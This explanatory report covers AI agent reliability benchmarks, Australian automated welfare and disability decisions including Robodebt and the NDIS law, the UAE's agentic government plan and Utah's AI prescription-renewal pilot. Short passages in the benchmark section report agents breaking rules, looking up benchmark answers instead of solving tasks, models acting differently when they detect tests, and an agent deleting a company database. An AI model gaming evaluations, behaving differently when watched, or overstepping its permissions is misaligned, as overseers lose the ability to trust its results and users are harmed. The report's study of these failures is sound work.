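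Calibration improved in most recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, perhaps because a simulated customer's replies give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded. The τ-bench improvement is uncertain, though. According to captions in the paper's appendix, most models' confidence on τ-bench is no better than random for identifying correct work, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's score of 0.72.

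Sensitivity to wording fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but it still differed widely among models and was higher on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do no harm, while on GAIA one can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

The safety measure used GPT-4o to check each transcript for broken rules, such as wrong refunds, unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. An agent can break a rule and still finish the task correctly, for instance by changing the right booking without checking who is calling.

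Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average doesn't hide rare but serious harm. They also score severity separately, because accuracy alone would count misnaming a folder the same as deleting a company's database, as happened in the Replit incident.

### Whether people can forecast failures

How hard a task looks to a user is an imperfect guide to whether an agent will fail at it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared people's ratings of how hard questions were with the performance of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but even the larger models failed on some easy ones, so there was no difficulty level below which people could safely stop checking. The larger models were also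 less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

Those models are now several generations old, but the unevenness persists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated models' accuracy when judging whether answers were correct, even though they could see the answers and the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from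 wrong ones.

This supports giving reviewers an accurate signal of uncertainty. However, the participants judged answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A caseworker who has to forecast how an agent will handle a claim over many steps has less information to base the forecast on.

### Task length and the demand for reliability

Task length may also help predict whether an agent will succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times people with relevant skills on a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

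METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. A simple calculation shows why the second figure is so much lower. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a mistake that makes the task fail in every minute of work. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour could then handle tasks of 19 minutes at 80% success, 9 minutes at 90%, and about 52 seconds at 99%.

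The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider than this simple model predicts. In November 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, whereas the simple model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was nearly five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Opus 4.5 completed some long tasks and failed some short ones, so task length was a poorer guide to which tasks it would fail than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

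These estimates are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and in May 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The percentages are also averages across many tasks of a given length, so a user cannot tell from them whether the agent will fail on her own task.

### What the results mean for hospitals, courts and agencies

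A benchmark score can misstate how well an agent performs even on the benchmark's own tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Princeton project, found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving its tasks. When the team audited GAIA for the reliability study, they found that agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from copies on the web. They closed these routes before publishing the final results. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently once deployed.

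GAIA and τ-bench also have answer keys, which courts often lack because two competent judges may decide the same dispute differently. A doctor may learn only weeks later whether a treatment was right. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that engineers traditionally define reliability by an agreed idea of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents currently lack all three.

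An agency can gather some of the missing evidence by testing the agent on the agency's own cases. It might take 200 closed benefit claims that experienced officials agree were decided correctly, run each through the agent five times, and repeat the test with the claimants' statements reworded. If the award changes between identical runs, the agent's decisions vary randomly. If it changes only when the wording does, claimants who write poorly may be losing money they are entitled to.

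Such a test would still miss deliberate attempts to manipulate the agent, which the Princeton study excluded, and claims that arise under a new law. Closed claims on which officials agree are also probably easier than those that end in an appeal.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable acting alone. If such an agent decided 1,000 claims a week, it would get about 100 wrong, and the office would have no reliable way to tell which ones.

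The published scores may not apply to the agent that an agency buys. The team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results, and it has paused adding new models to its wider leaderboard, *HAL*. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On another HAL benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the software the team had used before. An agency therefore needs to test the complete system it plans to use, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

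## Automated government decisions, from Robodebt to agents with discretion

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. Its software had almost no discretion and always calculated the same debt from the same records, so running it repeatedly to check for consistency would not have revealed the errors. Australia has since moved towards automating decisions that used to depend on an official's judgement. In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government's sectors and services to agents.

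### How averaging created false debts

A person's benefit in Australia can depend on what she earns in each fortnight. Robodebt spread her income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights instead of using her actual fortnightly earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income while claiming. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The program calculates that she should have received only A$200 a fortnight. It bills her A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total of A$5,200 that she does not owe.

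Robodebt's formula gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but the wrong answer when earnings vary. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026) notes that the departments concerned already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes. Officials could therefore have predicted whose results would be wrong.

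The Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt. Carney takes these figures from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. He puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), add that the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases.

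The Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful. An average does not show what someone earned in any particular fortnight, so the government had no real evidence for the debts it claimed. Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof by making the woman in the example show that she did not owe money, when the government should have had to show that she did. She had to do this through an online system, the Online Compliance Intervention, instead of dealing with an official. A Federal Court order had already described such decisions as legally irrational in November 2019, about three years after the scheme began.

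### Why a simple rule was not enough

Robodebt's designers could predict the debts it would raise, but the people it billed usually could not. The scheme's consistency increased the harm because it applied the same mistake to everyone with uneven earnings. Officials working case by case also make mistakes, but an official who asks for payslips will notice that a claimant had no job in the fortnights in question, and Robodebt had removed the officials who might have noticed this.

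A small audit could have found the fault. If even half the debts were false, a random sample of 20 would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing no false debts. But the auditor would have had to compare each debt with the person's actual earnings, because running the formula again would have repeated the error. Someone would then have needed the power to stop the scheme. Carney describes an almost total breakdown of the institutions that should have stopped it, including tribunals and ombudsman offices.

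Robodebt shows that a decision can need no discretion and still rest on the wrong formula. This is awkward for a common rule about which decisions a government may automate. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a now-defunct Australian advisory body, recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) describes the country's new welfare law in similar terms. In it, the minister responsible promises to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The minister also promises legal requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight, which matter because limiting automation to such decisions does not prevent errors like Robodebt's.

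Australian law never adopted the council's limit as a general rule. In *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, Jobberns and Guihot (2024) found 35 federal laws that let computers make decisions, most of which passed with little or no debate on the point. The social security provision, which dates from 2001, lets the head of the department arrange for programs to make any decision that he or she could make under social security law, whether it requires arithmetic or judgement. The law then treats the program's decision as the department head's own.

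### The aged-care assessment tool

Australia's health department introduced its Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024 to set funding for older people who need care. A human assessor collects information about the person, and the tool assigns a level of support. Assessors had to accept the tool's result, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to Parliament from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026).

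Here the software made the decision using facts the assessor supplied, whereas software usually advises and a person decides. An assessor who thought a result was wrong could not change it, so correction depended on the older person asking for a review. Because assessors could influence the result only through the information they entered, a conscientious assessor had a reason to slant her answers until the tool produced the level she thought was right. That would also corrupt the records needed to check the tool later.

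iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the tool became mandatory in November 2025. In many cases, people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined came out with less support than before. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by March 2026, and Brennan and colleagues cite a 50% rise in demand for advocacy services. These figures show that many people were unhappy with their results, but they do not give an error rate. That would require the number of assessments and the share of reviews that changed the outcome. The number of requests may also understate the problem, because frail people are among the least likely to pursue a complaint.

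The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, confirmed an inquiry in April 2026. A cross-party group of senators then got a bill through the Senate that would require the tool to support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

The government later offered a narrower remedy. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complains on her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the remedy covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who believes that a man belongs one level higher might also see how the tool could have placed him where it did, and so might struggle to call the result clearly incorrect. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, an item on a news aggregator, reports that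 a Senate committee has called for immediate changes to the law so that healthcare professionals can override the assessment algorithms.

### The disability insurance law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a neutral summary of the bill as the government introduced it on 14 May. The budget expected NDIS spending over four years to be A$37.8 billion below earlier projections. The bill mainly aimed to slow the growth of that spending, but one part dealt with automation.

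The bill is now law. The lower house amended it on 1 July and the Senate voted 28 to 12 in favour on 18 August, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) confirms that Parliament passed it the next day.

Section 59B lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to make decisions under listed provisions. The decisions include paying or rejecting claims and approving some participants' support plans. Section 59C lets the minister add provisions to the list through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) confirms that the programs may make "evaluative determinations". This term covers exercising a discretion,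 making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claimant meets a requirement.

Under section 59D, the chief executive must publish a decision tree before a program can make an evaluative determination. The tree lists circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to identify, and a person decides any case that fits none of them. In the department's example, a program could approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment if the price is below a set threshold, the item is on an approved list and the purchase is consistent with the participant's plan.

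A program that follows such a tree has no discretion. The chief executive exercises discretion once, in advance, for everyone whose case matches a branch. The program is therefore more predictable than an agent that weighs each case, but it cannot respond to facts that nobody listed beforehand.

Suppose one branch of the decision tree refuses any claim for a second wheelchair within five years. If a man claims a replacement in that time because a flood destroyed his wheelchair, the program refuses him. Under the law, a case goes to a person when it matches no branch, but having an unusual feature that the tree doesn't cover is not enough to send it there. The chief executive could add a branch for floods, but would have to think of it first.

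The tree also can't determine the outcome until the program has established the facts. Checking a price or an approved list is a simple lookup, but deciding whether a purchase is consistent with a written plan may require interpretation. If the agency used a language model for that step, the same claim could meet a branch's condition on one run and fail it on the next.

### The government's case and its critics

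The government wants automation to make NDIS services faster and more consistent. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that a person remains responsible under the law. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what an official could lawfully do. These steps may include legal advice and testing. If the chief executive is satisfied that a decision is not "correct or preferable", they can replace it and backdate the new decision to the day of the original.

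Under other provisions, any notice that the agency would have to send the participant anyway must state that a program made the decision, and the annual report must include information on decisions that the chief executive replaced. The lower house added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start and required an independent review in 2029 of all the changes, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

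Brennan and colleagues, writing before these amendments, call the explicit automation of discretionary decisions unprecedented in Australian law, to their knowledge. The qualifier "explicit" is needed because the two-sentence provision for social security already covers discretionary decisions implicitly, as Jobberns and Guihot point out. That provision requires no decision tree and no notice that a program was involved, so the NDIS law is, as written, more restrictive.

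Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher object mainly to the kind of decision being automated. They have little objection to a computer doing arithmetic, but they think someone who understands a disabled person's circumstances should decide how much support that person needs, because the decision means weighing considerations that have no single right answer. The department would reply that its decision trees cover only the cases in which officials would all decide the same way.

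The two sides are closer than they appear on automatic approvals. Brennan and colleagues would generally forbid automating discretion but would allow it where the result clearly benefits the person. The department's equipment example meets that condition. Suppose 1,000 people claim for A$300 items and 3% of them should be refused. Approving every claim automatically costs A$9,000 in undeserved payments, whereas paying an official A$40 to check each one would cost A$40,000. Automatic refusals are different, because a mistake harms a participant who may not challenge it. The department's description of a decision tree includes branches that always end in "no".

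Santow and Sacher wrote in June that the bill would remove the usual internal review by a more senior officer and let the chief executive decide whether to intervene. They pointed to visa decisions, where an override replaced internal review and is used only in exceptional cases. The department maintains that existing rights to have a decision reconsidered on its merits remain the same whether a person or a program made it. Its memorandum supports that claim for decisions that already carry a right of review. The law does not create a right of review for other decisions, so a participant has to rely on a complaint or on the chief executive's power to replace the decision.

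A person involved in a decision normally may not carry out its internal review. The law treats a program's decision as the chief executive's own, so section 59B(6) makes an exception that would let the chief executive review it personally. Brennan and colleagues wanted other officers to have the power to replace automated decisions too. The scheme has more than 770,000 participants, so a power that one person must exercise is likely to help few of them.

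The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists safeguards on debts among the Senate's August changes, but no further change to automation. The agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover it. All of these safeguards would have helped people caught by Robodebt. However, the same law requires participants to keep payment records for three years and can turn a payment into a debt if they do not. The Senate's changes let participants offer other evidence that they received a service, but they must still produce it themselves.

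### Chaney's bill and the government's framework

The Royal Commission recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions across government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both. It consulted on a framework from late 2024, and in 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one that would recognise "the importance of ensuring fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", as iTnews reports. Chaney said in September that the framework still did not exist.

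Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The government's framework has an aim but no clauses to compare with hers, so the NDIS law is the best available guide to the safeguards the government has been willing to legislate. The table draws on Chaney's summary and on The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), which reported her speech.

| Safeguard | NDIS law | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|
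| Reach | Provisions listed in the NDIS Act and any the minister adds | All federal departments and agencies |
| Disclosure | A public statement on the agency's website; notices tell participants that a program took the decision | Transparency about where agencies automate decisions |
| Human control | A person decides cases that match no branch; the chief executive can replace a program's decision | Mandatory oversight and the power to override, for high-risk decisions |
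| Review on request | Existing rights continue, and the law adds none | A fast right to review |
| Outside scrutiny | One independent review of the law, in 2029 | A body to monitor automation, as the Royal Commission recommended |

Chaney's bill would cover the aged-care tool, which the NDIS law does not. How much the bill protects people depends heavily on which decisions count as high-risk. Refusing a A$300 item looks minor to an agency with a budget in the billions, but it may determine whether the claimant can leave the house.

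Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people and can free staff for harder ones. She also cites a survey of more than 760 people in her own constituency, in which more than 80% were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. Their views may not represent those of the country.

An override and a right to review might not have stopped Robodebt. An official who could override a debt would have changed nothing if she had been told to trust the averaged figure. Review would have helped the people who asked for it, one at a time, while the formula kept producing debts for other people. Carney similarly thinks that Australia's reforms since then restore adequate ways to correct individual decisions but do too little about faults that affect everyone in a system.

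Brennan and colleagues propose that the law require notification of errors in automated systems, as well as testing and external oversight. If a tribunal found that a formula had produced one false debt, the agency would have to look for the others. A monitoring body could do the same if it had access to individual cases and the power to halt a program.

People also have to know that software was involved in a decision before they can object to its use. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on how it used the technology.

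Older software has these problems too. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australian pensions. The audit estimated that the system had underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. They also describe a compliance system that cancelled jobseekers' income support. In a 2025 report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

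### The United Arab Emirates' target

The Australian dispute is about programs that must follow a published decision tree, but the United Arab Emirates has announced a much broader plan. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the country's prime minister set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". His reasons were lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. The government plans to introduce the agents across ministries in phases and to keep assessing performance and impact.

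He also said that AI models can now carry out a series of actions without human intervention. The remark did not commit the government to removing people from any particular decision.

The target's effect depends on what the government counts. The announcement refers in different places to half of sectors, half of sectors and services, and half of sectors, services and operations. A ministry with ten services could meet the target by handing agents its five simplest, such as reissuing a lost certificate, without letting them decide anything contentious. Another could reach the same share by automating decisions on who receives housing assistance.

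The prime minister said the government would judge ministers and officials on their ability to adopt the new system, their speed in doing so and their mastery of the tools. He did not list the accuracy of an agent's decisions as a criterion. Officials judged this way have a reason to put an agent into service before anyone knows its error rate, and less reason to send difficult cases back to staff.

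In May the project was still at the planning stage. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the team was identifying the requirements and mechanisms it needed to reach the target. Neither announcement names an agent already making decisions under the plan. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov service, which renews licences, belongs to one emirate's government, so it does not show that the federal project has begun operating.

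The two announcements also leave open whether an official must approve a refusal, whether a resident can ask for a person to reconsider it, and who would be accountable for a mistake. The government may settle these questions ministry by ministry as the plan proceeds. Until it publishes the answers, residents cannot tell what they could do about a decision against them.

Officials in other countries are working on the same questions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set up a working group on agents in government. Its members introduced the group on 25 September in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), writing for themselves and not for the OECD or its member governments. They expect agents to bring real value to public services, but they think capabilities are advancing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe, secure and trustworthy.

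The group describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries while the agent plans the steps. It has not settled how a government should maintain its standards when agents work this way, or what governing with agents should look like in practice. Its members do not expect one answer to suit every country, because legal systems, administrative traditions and technical capacities differ.

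## Renewing prescriptions by AI in Utah

Since around the start of 2026, software from the health technology company Doctronic has assessed Utah residents' requests to renew prescriptions. Under a written schedule, physicians check every decision at first and fewer as the trial goes on. The Emirates, by contrast, have not said when an official must check an agent's decision. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Doctronic programme is the first state-approved one in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in renewal decisions.

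The patient is both the user and the person affected, and Doctronic is the deployer. Doctronic wants the software to act alone because doctors are scarce in much of Utah and many renewals follow a standard set of questions.

### Following one renewal

Suppose a man in a rural county has run out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and has no refills left. On Doctronic's website he confirms that he is in Utah, names the drug and picks a pharmacy. He then uploads his ID and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The main steps appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

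1. The system discloses that it is AI and explains how to complain to the state. He has to acknowledge this before going further.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose and matches the name to his ID. If it can't, it turns him away with an email address for technical support.
3. The system checks his prescription history with Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician.
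4. It asks what he takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests he was due to have.
5. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the system does not clear can have a free video visit.

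The system uses most of its discretion in the last two steps. A simple script could match a name to a label, but if the man writes that he has been "a bit dizzy in the mornings", the system has to judge whether his blood pressure may now be too low. He cannot easily predict whether the system will refer him to a physician because of that remark.

The system is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a dose or treatment plan, or renew a controlled drug. It can renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them injectable. These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, but a wrong renewal can still keep a patient on a drug they should have stopped taking.

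### The three phases

Under the agreement, physicians review the system's decisions less closely as it handles more patients.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals | Monthly |

Phase one is prior approval, phase two is an audit of every case, and phase three is an audit of a sample. If reviewers are equally careful in the first two phases, they catch as many errors in phase two as in phase one, but may catch them after the patient has started taking the drug.

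Medical Economics and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the threshold in the agreement is the first 250 patients, whatever they take. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drug, so the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system could act alone on every class.

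Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. For the 1,000 patients in phase two, that would be much less checking than the signed agreement requires. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 the state still said that a clinician would review each phase two prescription soon after it was issued.

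Phase one was still running when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot seven months in, around August 2026. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), published on 12 October, treated the reduction in oversight as a future step. Because the article is a short commentary, it is only weak evidence that physicians were still approving every renewal in the autumn.

The agreement's initial 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 months. If the pilot was still in phase one by then, the later phases depend on an extension or a new agreement. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach to start the next phase.

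### The first five months

The state published results in May. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests to make them easier to compare. It does not show the actual number of cases.

| System's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved on the information available | 22 |
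| Escalate (28%) | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. A physician who disagreed usually wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

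Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. Since phase one covers 250 patients, the sample was probably no more than a few hundred requests, although one patient can renew several drugs. If it included 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 84% to 95%.

The 97% figure is also less reassuring because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the recommended renewals.

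Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, using the information that the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not know about it. An independent reviewer could test for this by calling a sample of patients and taking their histories again. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun but gives no results. It also reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair benchmark for a judgement on which physicians differ, but two physicians who read the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

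There is less evidence about patients' health. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of them were due to be measured in later phases.

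Before the launch, Doctronic relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of renewals, because urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

The 87 overly cautious escalations per 1,000 requests make patients wait for a physician they may not need. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state said it welcomed caution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it. A looser setting might also approve some of the 193 requests that did need a physician. The results from the first five months would not show how many, because Doctronic collected them under the stricter setting.

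### What 250 reviews can rule out

Suppose physicians review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no harmful errors. If the system makes such errors independently at a rate p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^250

If about 1.2% of renewals were harmful, the probability of a clean record would be 5%. A clean record therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1.2%, or 12 harmful renewals in every 1,000. If the next 1,000 reviews are also clean, this upper limit falls to about 0.24%.

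The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, perhaps because they have come to trust the system, the limit after 250 clean reviews doubles to 2.4%. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that physicians under pressure to work fast may approve the system's output without properly checking it. It wants regulators to require records of when clinicians override the software.

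The limit on the error rate is much higher for any one class of drug. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28. Finding no errors in 28 reviews would still be consistent with an error rate of about 10%. The rule described in the news reports, with 250 reviews per class, would have lowered that limit to 1.2% for each class. The agreement instead counts patients across all classes, so it could let the system renew blood thinners without prior review mainly because it had done well with allergy tablets and vitamin D.

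In phase three, a 10% sample includes on average one of every ten harmful renewals, and it does not help the other nine patients. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is harmful, the sample would first include a harmful renewal after ten months on average, or after 20 months with a 5% sample. A monthly review may also come after a patient has finished a 30-day supply.

Doctronic could find more of the serious errors with the same amount of work by choosing cases according to risk. If 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, physicians could review all 50 and a random 50 of the rest, for the same total of 100 reviews. However, errors with other drugs would be about half as likely to appear in the sample.

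### What a dispensing record leaves out

On 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full medical records. The Surescripts dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a reaction after a single dose, or a note that a doctor has stopped a drug. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant might be newly diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug unsuitable but would not change the dispensing record.

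The office compares this with ordinary refills. Clinicians often approve requests from a queue with limited review of recent results, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring full records from Doctronic would therefore hold software to a higher standard than several existing services.

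But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Full records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is Doctronic's purpose, because the right dose can change with a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood.

The memorandum sets out three options. Under a strict rule, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under a softer rule, Doctronic would recommend these steps and record why a patient declined. The third option is to change nothing. The office chose the softer rule because it thought a strict one would exclude people without a regular doctor, by its estimate about 22% of Utah adults. But those people could still take the free appointment, so the strict rule would exclude only patients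 who declined it.

The office also argues that full records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The same memorandum gives kidney, liver and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a full record.

For some of the riskier drugs on the list, the office proposed specific rules:

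| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting painkillers and medical procedures before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; limit the first supply to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
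| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short tapering courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules remove the system's discretion where a mistake could be most dangerous. A patient on apixaban who reports unusual bruising can expect her case to go to a physician, but the screening relies on her noticing and reporting the bruises. The state's slides later showed that one drug had been removed from the list but did not name it.

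### The cost of missed medication

The memorandum also cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable health spending. Getting an appointment with a new doctor in Utah can take weeks or months, while the system could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. Without an AI renewal, the man who has run out of lisinopril may go untreated for several weeks.

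Difficulty in renewing a prescription accounts for only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 of the 125,000 deaths, but his examples of friction include people who cannot afford their medicine, which faster renewal would not make cheaper. Other patients stop taking their drugs because of side effects, or forget to take them. To measure the benefit, the state would need to compare how regularly users of the service and similar non-users take their drugs.

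### The medical board's case for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

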